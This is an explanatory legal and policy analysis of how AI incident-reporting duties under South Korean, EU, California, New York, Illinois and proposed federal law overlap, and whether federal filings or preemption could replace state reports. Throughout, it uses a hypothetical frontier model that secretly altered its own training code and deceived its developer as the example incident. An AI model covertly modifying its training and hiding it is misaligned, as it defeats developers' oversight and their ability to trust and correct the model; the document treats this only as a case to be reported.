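South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users. Developers of systems above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks, set up a process to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The submission resembles a periodic account of risk management more than an incident report, because the act sets no deadline for reporting individual events.

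The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an event, including the date, the system involved, and the type and severity of harm. Only seven are mandatory. The OECD distinguishes an incident, where harm has occurred, from a hazard, where harm could plausibly occur. The case of the model that hid its changes would be a hazard. If governments adopted this vocabulary, officials in Sacramento and Brussels could record the event the same way and compare it with others.

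The framework is voluntary, however, and each government decides whether companies must report hazards, how quickly, to whom, and with what penalty for not reporting. The European Commission says in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* that it seeks alignment with the framework, but the draft guidance concerns high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

### Could one document meet both sets of rules?

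One document could work for an incident that qualifies under both the state laws and the Code. The table compares the contents that the state laws require with those in the Code.

| Field | American state report | European report under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Date of the incident | Start and end dates |
| What happened | Short, plain description | Chain of events and a description of the evidence on the model's role |
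| Why the event qualifies | Required | Not listed |
| Whether it involved internal use | Required | Not listed |
| Harm and victims | Not listed | Required |
| Model involved | Not listed | Required |
| Company's response | Not listed | Required |
| Recommended action by authorities | Not listed | Required |
| Root cause and related patterns, such as near misses | Not listed | Required in the final report, earlier if available |

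The European and American reports have only the date and the description in common. But a company could write the European version, add a sentence on why the event meets the American definition and another on internal use, and send the result to every office. It would have to meet the shortest deadline, usually the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or two days if the model had disrupted critical infrastructure. The Code allows for this, since a signatory can note which facts it doesn't yet have. Some companies might still prefer two documents, because a combined one would give the states much more information than their laws require.

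Combining the periodic reports is harder. A framework document from METR (2025) puts model reports and internal-use risk reports in the same chapter but under separate headings, and companies have legal reasons to keep them separate. The quarterly American summary covers a company's internal use of all its frontier models, while a Model Report is due every six months and usually covers one model on the European market. A company could include the same account of how it uses AI in research in both, but nothing in the Code clearly requires a full account of a model that it never releases. The AI Office might learn about that model only from the Model Report's high-level description of how the company's future models may differ from its current ones.

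## When does a federal filing satisfy a state law?

A developer that sends the same document to every office saves some drafting but still has to make every filing. It can skip a state filing only under a deeming provision, which treats meeting one government's rule as meeting another's. California, New York and Illinois each have one, but all three accept only U.S. federal standards, so a report to the EU's AI Office or to another state doesn't count. The provisions have had no practical effect so far, because no state appears to have designated a federal standard and there are hardly any to designate.

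### How California's provision works

California's provision is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, the same section that requires incident reports. It begins with the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, the document must meet two tests:

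- It imposes or states standards or requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," those in section 22757.13.
- It is "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk".

The statute adds that the document does not need to require any report to California.

Cal OES has a lot of discretion. Because the statute uses "may", Cal OES can decline to designate a federal standard that passes both tests. The statute also doesn't define "substantially equivalent". If everything else matched, a 20-day federal deadline would probably be close enough to California's 15 days, but a 60-day deadline probably wouldn't.

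Cal OES's designation of a federal standard does not change a developer's obligations until the developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to use that standard. The law then treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. Section 22757.13 also requires a 24-hour warning for imminent danger. If Cal OES designated a federal standard without such a warning, a developer would probably still owe the warning under state law. The developer could argue that meeting the whole federal standard satisfies the whole section, but that reading would give "to the extent that" little effect.

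A developer that makes the declaration and then breaks the federal standard also violates California's law. Suppose the federal deadline is stricter, at 72 hours, and a company files with both governments on the fifth day. If it made the declaration, it has broken both laws, although it would otherwise have met California's deadline with ten days to spare. A careful lawyer might well advise against making the declaration, since all the company gains is skipping a short form with four items.

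It is less clear that California could fine the company. The penalty section applies only to a large developer that fails to send a required document, makes a misleading statement, departs from its own safety framework, or fails to report an incident "as required by Section 22757.13". The attorney general would argue that, after the declaration, section 22757.13 requires whatever the federal standard requires. The company would answer that it reported the incident within the 15 days the section allows.

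The arrangement ends for every developer when Cal OES revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal standard stops meeting the tests. A developer can also end it for itself by revoking its declaration at any time, without notice. The statute doesn't address incidents discovered before a developer revokes, so a company about to miss a 72-hour federal deadline might revoke on the third day and claim California's 15 days instead.

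A federal standard could also lose its status if California changed its own law, because the tests compare the two. Such a change is plausible. In August 2026, OpenAI said that the state's framework should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. If California cut its deadline to 24 hours, Cal OES could hardly keep a 15-day federal standard on its list.

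### What California would and would not receive

The federal standard need not require a report to California, so a developer could report a serious incident to the federal government and send the state nothing. Cal OES would know which companies had made declarations, but not whether they had had incidents. The state could still pursue a company that broke the federal standard, but it would first have to learn that an incident had occurred and that the company hadn't reported it properly. It would have to learn this from federal officials, if they chose to share it, or from a whistleblower, a member of the public or a journalist.

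Cal OES also couldn't send the governor or the legislature a report it never received, and a falling count in its annual summary might only mean that several companies had switched to federal filing.

A federal filing would not replace the internal-use risk summary. The deeming provision covers compliance with "this section", meaning section 22757.13, but the duty to send the summary comes from section 22757.12(d), which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page cites. The duties to publish a safety framework and transparency reports would also continue, because they are in section 22757.12 too.

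Section 22757.13(b) does mention the summaries, but it only requires Cal OES to set up a confidential way to submit them and to limit who can read them. It gives developers no duty to be excused from. The designation tests also concern only how the federal standard handles incident reporting. It would be strange if a federal rule that didn't mention internal use could cancel a report about it.

For models that a company uses to do AI research, California would thus keep the company's own risk assessment but lose the reports of what the models had done. This seems backwards. If a company described the risk from internal use as low in a summary, Cal OES could no longer compare that claim with an incident report from the same quarter.

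### New York's copies and Illinois's audits

New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the incident-reporting section of the state's General Business Law, uses the same two tests. The section covers incident reports and internal-use summaries, so a clause modeled exactly on California's might have excused both. Lawmakers avoided this by limiting the clause to subdivision 3, which covers incidents. Summaries are still due under subdivision 2.

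New York also requires a developer that follows a federal standard to send the state a copy of each required incident report when it sends the original. The developer still reports to both the federal and state offices, but it can use the federal form and content for both. The copy rule applies to reports "required by such federal standards", so a company following voluntary guidance could claim that the guidance required nothing and that it owes the state no copy. New York's regulator would presumably reply that the company had chosen to be bound by the guidance.

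Illinois's "Interoperability" provision is the hardest to satisfy and potentially the most generous. The Illinois General Assembly kept the test for incident reporting but tightened the purpose test, so the federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act. The standard must also subject large developers to independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the other two states have no audit condition. The federal audits might therefore have to cover more than the state's own, which address incident reporting only indirectly.

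A developer that follows such a standard counts as complying with "this Act", not just one section of it. Read literally, this could excuse the internal-use summaries, the safety framework and the state audit, and perhaps even registration and fees. Morrison Foerster takes it to cover only the "corresponding requirements", which is more plausible, because a federal rule on incidents doesn't replace a state fee. On that reading, the developer would still have to file the summaries unless the federal standard also covered internal use. If it covered both incidents and internal use, Illinois could receive no reports on either, because it doesn't ask for copies of the federal filings.

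| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates a federal standard | Cal OES may, by regulation | The new office in the Department of Financial Services may, by regulation | The emergency management agency must, on its website, after consulting the attorney general |
| Must the federal standard require audits? | No | No | Yes |
| State filings it can replace | Incident reports | Incident reports, except that the state gets a copy | Incident reports, and possibly internal-use summaries |
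| If the developer breaks the federal standard | It also violates state law | Same | Same |
| What ends the arrangement | The developer revokes its declaration, or the state revokes the designation | Same | The developer revokes its declaration; the effect of the state withdrawing a designation is unclear |

The Illinois agency "shall" designate at least one federal standard, although none may exist when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers presumably meant that the agency must act once a standard qualifies. They were less careful about what happens when a standard stops qualifying. The agency must update its website, but the text lets a developer's deemed compliance continue until the developer itself revokes it. A court would probably still hold that a standard counts only while the agency lists it.

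### Has any state designated a federal standard?

As of early December 2026, apparently no federal filing satisfies a state law. California's is the only one of the three state laws in force, and Cal OES's page describes both state filings without mentioning a federal alternative. The law firm Davis Polk's guide to New York's amended law found that no federal incident-reporting standard of this kind existed. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* still treated a comprehensive federal framework as something Congress might enact.

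The existing federal arrangements fall far short of satisfying state law. The testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are deals with individual companies, not laws, regulations or guidance documents. An executive order also created a voluntary federal regime for frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power brings a model under the regime. So even if federal officials added incident reporting, Cal OES would have to check that the regime covered the same models as state law.

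A federal contract could also relieve a company of its state duty. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a contract with a defense agency barred a company from disclosing anything about a particular model, the company could claim that it owed California no incident reports about that model. It would not need a designation, declaration or equivalent federal standard to make this claim. The word "strictly" suggests that the exemption is narrow, but the act does not require a company to tell the state when it relies on the exemption.

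### A mandatory federal standard and a voluntary one

Suppose a federal agency adopted a rule requiring all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours, and the rule used California's definition of an incident and included the 24-hour warning for imminent danger. It would easily pass both of California's tests, since its deadline is shorter than California's 15 days.

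The short deadline alone would not be enough. Cal OES should reject the rule if it covers only incidents in which somebody was hurt, because it would then omit a model that deceives its developer without causing injury. Cal OES should also reject a rule limited to models already on the market, because California's duty covers models that are never released.

In the earlier case of the model that hid its changes to training code, discovered on February 1, 2027, the company would file with five offices if the federal rule were in place but no state had designated it: the federal agency, Cal OES, New York's office, and the emergency agency and attorney general in Illinois. California and New York could both designate the rule, but Illinois couldn't, because the rule doesn't require audits. If they did, the company could drop only the California report, since New York and both Illinois offices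 would still get their copies. If the federal rule also required suitable audits, the company could be left with only the federal report and the New York copy to file.

Suppose CAISI published guidance recommending reports of the same incidents within 15 days, with the same 24-hour warning and no penalty for ignoring the guidance. New York and Illinois would probably reject it because their deadline is 72 hours, but it could well qualify in California. California's statute refers to guidance documents and to standards that a document "states", and guidance is rarely binding. If a recommendation could never be substantially equivalent to a duty, the words "guidance document" would have almost no use.

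The guidance would, however, stop being voluntary for a company that used it to replace state filing. A company that ignored it would violate California's law until it revoked its declaration, and then the ordinary state duty would return. Violations could be hard to detect, because CAISI would have little reason to police a recommendation, and Cal OES would have no copies to help it notice a missing report. If the guidance recommended only "prompt" reports of "significant" events, it should not qualify as a substitute for state filing, because a company could follow it while reporting far less than California requires.

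### The companies' case for wider deeming

OpenAI asked California for a much broader arrangement seven weeks before SB 53 became law. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from the company's chief global affairs officer to Governor Newsom, proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant once it either signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI, so it was already well on the way to meeting both conditions.

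SB 53, as enacted, gives a developer credit only for incident reporting, and only to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard. Under OpenAI's proposal, signing would have been enough, and the credit would have covered California's requirements generally. OpenAI's letter includes no test of whether the other framework matched the state's, and no state penalty for breaking the other framework.

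Lehane's strongest argument is that federal and European bodies have the expertise to carry out safety reviews that a state can't, including tests that need sensitive information and national security knowledge. In the letter, he also warns against duplicated and inconsistent rules, which he argues would help Chinese competitors. In a summary published the next day, OpenAI (2025) claimed that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

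CAISI's expertise is a good reason for it, rather than Cal OES, to test models, but a much weaker reason for California not to receive a short report when something goes wrong. Agreements to test a model also don't require a company to report an incident that happens months later. Under the proposal, the company whose model hid its training changes would not have had to tell any government. The EU's rules would not have required a report because nobody was hurt, and an agreement limited to testing would not have required one either.

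The Code of Practice, however, requires much fuller reports than California does, and the EU can impose far larger fines than California can for breaking the law underlying the Code. California could reasonably accept a copy of a European report when the same incident qualifies under both sets of rules, but OpenAI asked for more than that.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by a critic writing as nomadsvagabonds, called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to be governed by the easiest rules. OpenAI had been fairly open about wanting relief from state rules. Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations* quotes Lehane saying that one incentive for working with the federal institute should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". The proposal could still be right if the state rules were redundant, but California's reporting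 duty was not, because no federal duty covered the same incidents.

In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but concluded that their reporting was uneven and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary.

The broader idea reappeared in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from the one that became law. It would have protected developers from liability for certain mass-casualty harms that they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that already had a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the EU's requirements or let a federal agency evaluate its models. As introduced, the bill did not require developers to report incidents. Unlike the three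 enacted laws, it would also have accepted compliance with another state's similar framework.

By July 2026 OpenAI was instead endorsing what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that become the basis for a national one (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Lehane counts incident reporting among the core elements of the state laws and wants federal law to require it, but still opposes states running highly technical reviews or managing national security risks. This position is much easier to defend than the 2025 letter's, because federal reporting would be mandatory before anyone relied on it to replace a state filing.

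The state tests don't guard very well against a federal duty that is mandatory but weak in practice. They cover the federal document and its purpose, but not whether the federal office has the staff to read reports or has ever penalized a company for failing to file one. A rule that nobody enforced could therefore meet the tests for years. Cal OES could refuse to designate such a rule, but once it had done so, the clause that requires it to revoke the designation would not apply merely because federal officials had stopped enforcing the rule.

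Federal standards can also end suddenly, as President Biden's reporting requirement did in January 2025. If a designated standard ended, Cal OES would have to revoke its regulation. Until it did, a company could claim to be complying with a standard that no longer existed, and might not report to anyone.

Morrison Foerster describes the states' approach as preserving state oversight and discretion. California keeps its discretion, but it can't oversee incidents it never hears about. New York's copy rule solves most of this problem with very little extra work for the developer, which has already written the report. If the federal office ignores the report, New York still has it. California would probably need to amend its statute to require the same.

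## Can the President, agencies or courts end state filing without Congress?

The President cannot end state filing by executive order, and no federal agency seems to have the authority to end it by regulation. A court could strike down a state's filing law as unconstitutional, but nobody appears to have sued over the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois.

The administration has instead tried several indirect routes. They start with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. An executive order instructs federal officials. It cannot displace state law by itself, because only the Constitution, treaties and federal laws rank above state law. Those federal laws include regulations that an agency issues under a power Congress gave it. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme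 Court said that the enforcement priorities of federal officers do not override state law. Trump's order doesn't claim to override state law either. It says that the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, and it directs officials to "check" the most onerous state laws until one exists.

### What the order has produced

The order told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, reports in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that the Justice Department set it up on January 9 and that no other agency met its deadline.

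The task force's first case concerned a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026). The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days after that. By July Colorado had repealed it, as Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Jung counts the case as a win for the task force, but we can learn little from it about filing laws. Colorado had already agreed to a pause, so the order is poor evidence of how a judge would rule if a state contested the suit. Colorado's law also aimed to control how AI systems treat people, whereas Illinois's frontier law, as the law firm Akerman points out, doesn't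 tell developers what their models should say or do. Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to securities law.

In August the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). That case isn't about reports to a government either. Jung expects the department to find it harder to bring cases without a private plaintiff, and the largest developers may not choose to challenge the filing laws. OpenAI, for example, endorsed the Illinois law, as Crowell & Moring note.

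The order also gave the Secretary of Commerce until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list must include any law that may compel developers "to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution, so state filing duties are an obvious candidate. In February, two members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to consider New York's law, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (2026). The department missed the deadline and had apparently not published a list by early December. Even if it named all three frontier laws, companies would have to obey them. The list would only identify potential targets for the task force and determine which states could lose money.

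That money comes from a $42.45 billion federal broadband program, of which about $21 billion remains. The order tells the Commerce Department to make states with listed laws ineligible for the part not needed for building networks. On September 3 the department announced another round of construction and put off guidance on other uses. That guidance will have to specify which states cannot have the money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Congress set the terms of the program, and the order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so a state that lost money would have grounds to sue.

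The threat has had some effect anyway. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) credits it with persuading Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. The threat didn't stop New York from completing its law in March or Illinois from enacting one in July.

The order also directs every agency to consider whether it can give a state discretionary grants only if the state signs a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. This may be the closest the executive branch can get to ending state filing without a court. If New York signed such an agreement, a developer that failed to report an incident would still be breaking state law, but the state would have promised not to pursue the developer.

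### The FCC's reporting standard

The order's most relevant instruction on filing is to the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks. The chair, Brendan Carr, must open a proceeding to decide whether the FCC should set a national rule on what AI developers report and disclose, which would override any conflicting state laws. Carr said the next day that the FCC would do so, as Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*. But his 90 days to open the proceeding start only when the Commerce Department publishes its list, which it still hasn't done. In June, Jung described the FCC as "in limbo". Nothing in the order prevents Carr from starting sooner.

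The FCC had already asked about state AI laws in a separate inquiry, begun in September 2025, into obstacles to building wired networks. That inquiry relies on section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC override state rules that prohibit companies from offering telecommunications services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation on provisions concerning preemption*. Some industry groups supported the inquiry. A bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general replied that state AI laws are not "remotely related" to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. They also argued that the FCC has no statutory authority here and should leave preemption to Congress, according to State AG Report.

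The attorneys general have a much stronger argument. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't preempt state law unless Congress has given it that power. A developer that sends California a short report on a misbehaving model can still offer any telecommunications service, so section 253 doesn't seem to apply. Courts also no longer defer to the FCC's reading of ambiguous laws, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice for all agencies.

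The FCC or any other agency could replace state filing only if a statute gave it authority over AI developers' reports and let its rules override state rules. Without such a statute, an agency could publish a voluntary standard, which California could accept under its deeming provision.

The order gave a related task to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes a draft statement, open for comment until July 31, on when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. A duty to report an incident requires no such changes, so the statement should have little effect on filing.

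### Do differing state rules burden interstate business?

Trump argues in the order that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is especially hard on start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. The complaint has some force for AI law in general. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that 29 states enacted AI laws in roughly the first half of the year. The complaint is weaker for frontier reports, because only three states require them, in nearly identical words, and few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring say the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard. That helps companies worried about a patchwork, but it also means that three legislatures are setting policy for the whole country.

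The states reply that Congress could write a single rule but has not. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In September 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Even Jung, who favors federal oversight, concludes that only Congress has the authority to preempt state law broadly.

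The administration's constitutional argument against a patchwork of state laws relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because its practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

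Most of the justices kept an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on that test too, by five votes to four, though no single reason had majority support. They had alleged that farmers across the country would have to rebuild barns. A developer would have to argue that filing a four-item form is a greater burden than that, or that early warning of a catastrophe is a smaller benefit than the pork law's. Neither argument seems likely to succeed, and the three states treat local and out-of-state developers alike.

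A challenge to the laws' geographic reach would be stronger. *Ross* left room to challenge a state law that directly regulates dealings with no connection to the state. Illinois's incident-reporting clause has no geographic limit, so a company with no link to Illinois would have a good case if the state fined it over a model used only elsewhere. A court would probably read a geographic limit into the law rather than strike it down. HR Dive reports that xAI made a similar argument about Colorado regulating AI development elsewhere, but the repeal probably means no court will decide it.

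### Do state filings conflict with federal policy?

State law conflicts with federal law when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A developer can easily report to both California and the federal government. Congress has passed no frontier reporting law for the states to obstruct, and the "minimally burdensome" policy in the executive order is the President's, not Congress's.

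The administration could cite one precedent, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). In that case the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because it interfered with the President's foreign policy, even though no act of Congress had preempted it. But that policy was embodied in agreements with foreign governments, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Court confined such cases to a narrow set of circumstances. A domestic order about AI regulation falls well outside them. An international agreement on how governments share AI incident reports would strengthen the administration's argument.

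The executive branch can stop particular filings more easily than it can end the duty to file. If a model is used in a classified defense project, federal secrecy law could prevent the company from describing an incident to state officials. SB 53's exemption for strict conflicts with federal contracts could also apply.

### Compelled speech and confidential reports

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak. Courts are most suspicious when a state makes a company deliver the state's own message to the public. The trade group NetChoice objected to New York's mental health warnings for social media on this ground in November 2026 (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). Courts are more tolerant of rules that require a company to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own product, although they disagree about how far that tolerance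 extends beyond advertising.

A confidential incident report raises few of these problems, because the company describes an event in its own words to an office that needs to know about it, and the public never reads the report. A duty to publish is more vulnerable because it makes the company take a public position, possibly on a disputed question. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The companies filed these reports with the attorney general, but the state then made them public. A developer could cite the case to challenge the duty to publish a safety framework, arguing that experts disagree about catastrophic risk. If the developer won, the duty to file confidential reports could survive.

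Confidentiality doesn't remove all the legal risk. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities file the names of major donors confidentially with the state. The decision rested on donors' freedom of association, which has no obvious equivalent in a report about a model. But the Court also held it against California that officials had leaked some of the filings and seldom used them in investigations. A state that never read the internal-use summaries it collected would have a harder time defending the requirement.

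A 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, is a closer match. The same appeals court found that California probably could not make online businesses write confidential assessments of whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court objected that the law forced companies to give opinions and pushed them to censor lawful material. The first objection makes an internal-use summary easier to attack than an incident report, because the summary contains a company's judgment about risk. The states have two good answers. The summaries concern the operation of a dangerous technology, not what anyone may read, and the clause requiring them covers only assessments the company has already made.

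### What developers must file in the meantime

Developers must still file everything that state law requires. California currently requires incident reports and internal-use summaries. New York and Illinois will require both from January 1, 2027, and will also require large developers to register. European duties also continue, since neither the President nor an American court can suspend them.

A lawsuit would not end state filing until a judge blocked the law or the state agreed to stop enforcing it. Even then, the relief might protect only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court said federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. The case concerned a federal policy, but its reasoning should also apply to state laws. If xAI won an injunction against New York's reporting rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably still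 have to file there, and xAI would still have to file in California and Illinois.

Suppose the Commerce Department listed all three frontier laws on January 15, 2027, and the Justice Department sued all three states a week later. The developer that discovered on February 1 that its model had made hidden changes to training code would still have to meet all three states' deadlines, unless a judge had already blocked the laws.

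## What would the bills in Congress do to state filing?

Congress could end state filing with a single clause in a statute, but it hasn't done so. The main bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would send incident reports and internal-use summaries to a new office in the Commerce Department and stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the same areas. Its sponsors want it to replace the California, New York and Illinois laws. It is unclear whether the wording would do that, and some newer proposals would leave the state laws in place.

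### From a moratorium to a federal reporting duty

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill offered no federal reporting duty in exchange, and the Senate removed the moratorium almost unanimously that July. President Trump kept pressing for a national standard, declaring in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that made preemption a priority.

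A Senate bill from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would have displaced state laws only where they conflicted with its own provisions and would have let states go further, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*. State filing would probably have survived, because a developer can report the same event to federal and California authorities without breaking either law.

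On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined a three-year ban on state laws about AI development with new federal duties. These included incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

News accounts differed on whether the draft would override the state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* described a ban on "crafting or enforcing" laws that target model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also said the draft would preempt state laws related to AI development, which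 would seem to include all three frontier laws.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good. The sponsors took comments for seven weeks, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no expiry date, so the states' smaller loss of power would be permanent.

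### What developers would file with the Commerce Department

Section 4 of the U.S. House bill would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. As in Illinois, the period would start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts, a large developer would also send a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

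This is stricter than the state laws in several ways. Loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. If engineers concluded that they had lost control of the model that hid its changes to training code, they would have to report it without first deciding whether its deception showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The fines also apply to every frontier developer, whereas the state penalties for missing incident reports apply only to large ones. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million.

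The House bill's wording on internal-use summaries is also slightly stronger. The states require a summary of "any assessment" a company has made, and it may have made none. The bill requires "a summary of an assessment" on schedule, which more naturally means that the company must make one.

But only "large" developers would have to send summaries, which the bill defines as those that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion, kept its best model for its own research and sold almost nothing would owe incident reports but no summaries. The bill's ban on false statements is also narrower than the states' because it covers only the transparency reports that accompany a model's release. A misleading internal-use summary could still be a crime under the general federal law against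 lying to the government, but prosecutors would have to prove that the company lied knowingly.

For the largest companies, reports from an independent verifier would replace the summary as the government's main source on internal use. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization. The verifier would assess the risks of both internal use and release, and report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The duty could take a while to start, since it begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client.

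The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to suspend internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is probably the best reason to send reports to the department, because none of the three state frontier laws gives the office that receives reports a comparable power.

The new office would depend heavily on the Commerce Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Secretary would appoint this Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. A Secretary who found the reports inconvenient could choose someone unlikely to press companies about them.

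### Does "new" spare the laws already passed?

Section 9 covers three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. In these areas no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The bill does not define "new".

California would argue that "new" refers to time. SB 53's duties would already exist when the federal act passed, so the state could go on enforcing them. The June draft apparently banned enforcement of any law targeting model development, and a lawyer for the state would say the sponsors must have added "new" for a reason.

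A developer would answer that a law imposes new obligations whenever it creates duties that companies would not otherwise have, regardless of when the state passed it. If Congress only wanted to stop future laws, it could have banned states from adopting them and left out "enforce". The sponsors' explanation also helps the developer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples.

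Congress doesn't vote on a sponsor's summary, however, and the Supreme Court said in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that it focuses on the plain wording of an express preemption clause. The same decision dropped the usual presumption in favor of state law for such clauses, so the decision doesn't help either side much. The developer's reading makes "new" almost redundant, and California's reading does nearly the same to "enforce". The text seems to support both readings about equally, and the sponsors' stated purpose probably tips the balance toward preemption.

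A middle reading is possible, in which "new" means additional to the federal requirements, so that California could ask for the same facts as the Under Secretary but no more. Even on this reading, the clause seems to forbid a duty to send the same report to a second office, although the second copy would add no new content. The bill defines the incident-reporting area as reporting "to any State, agency, regulator, or other governmental entity", which covers that duty.

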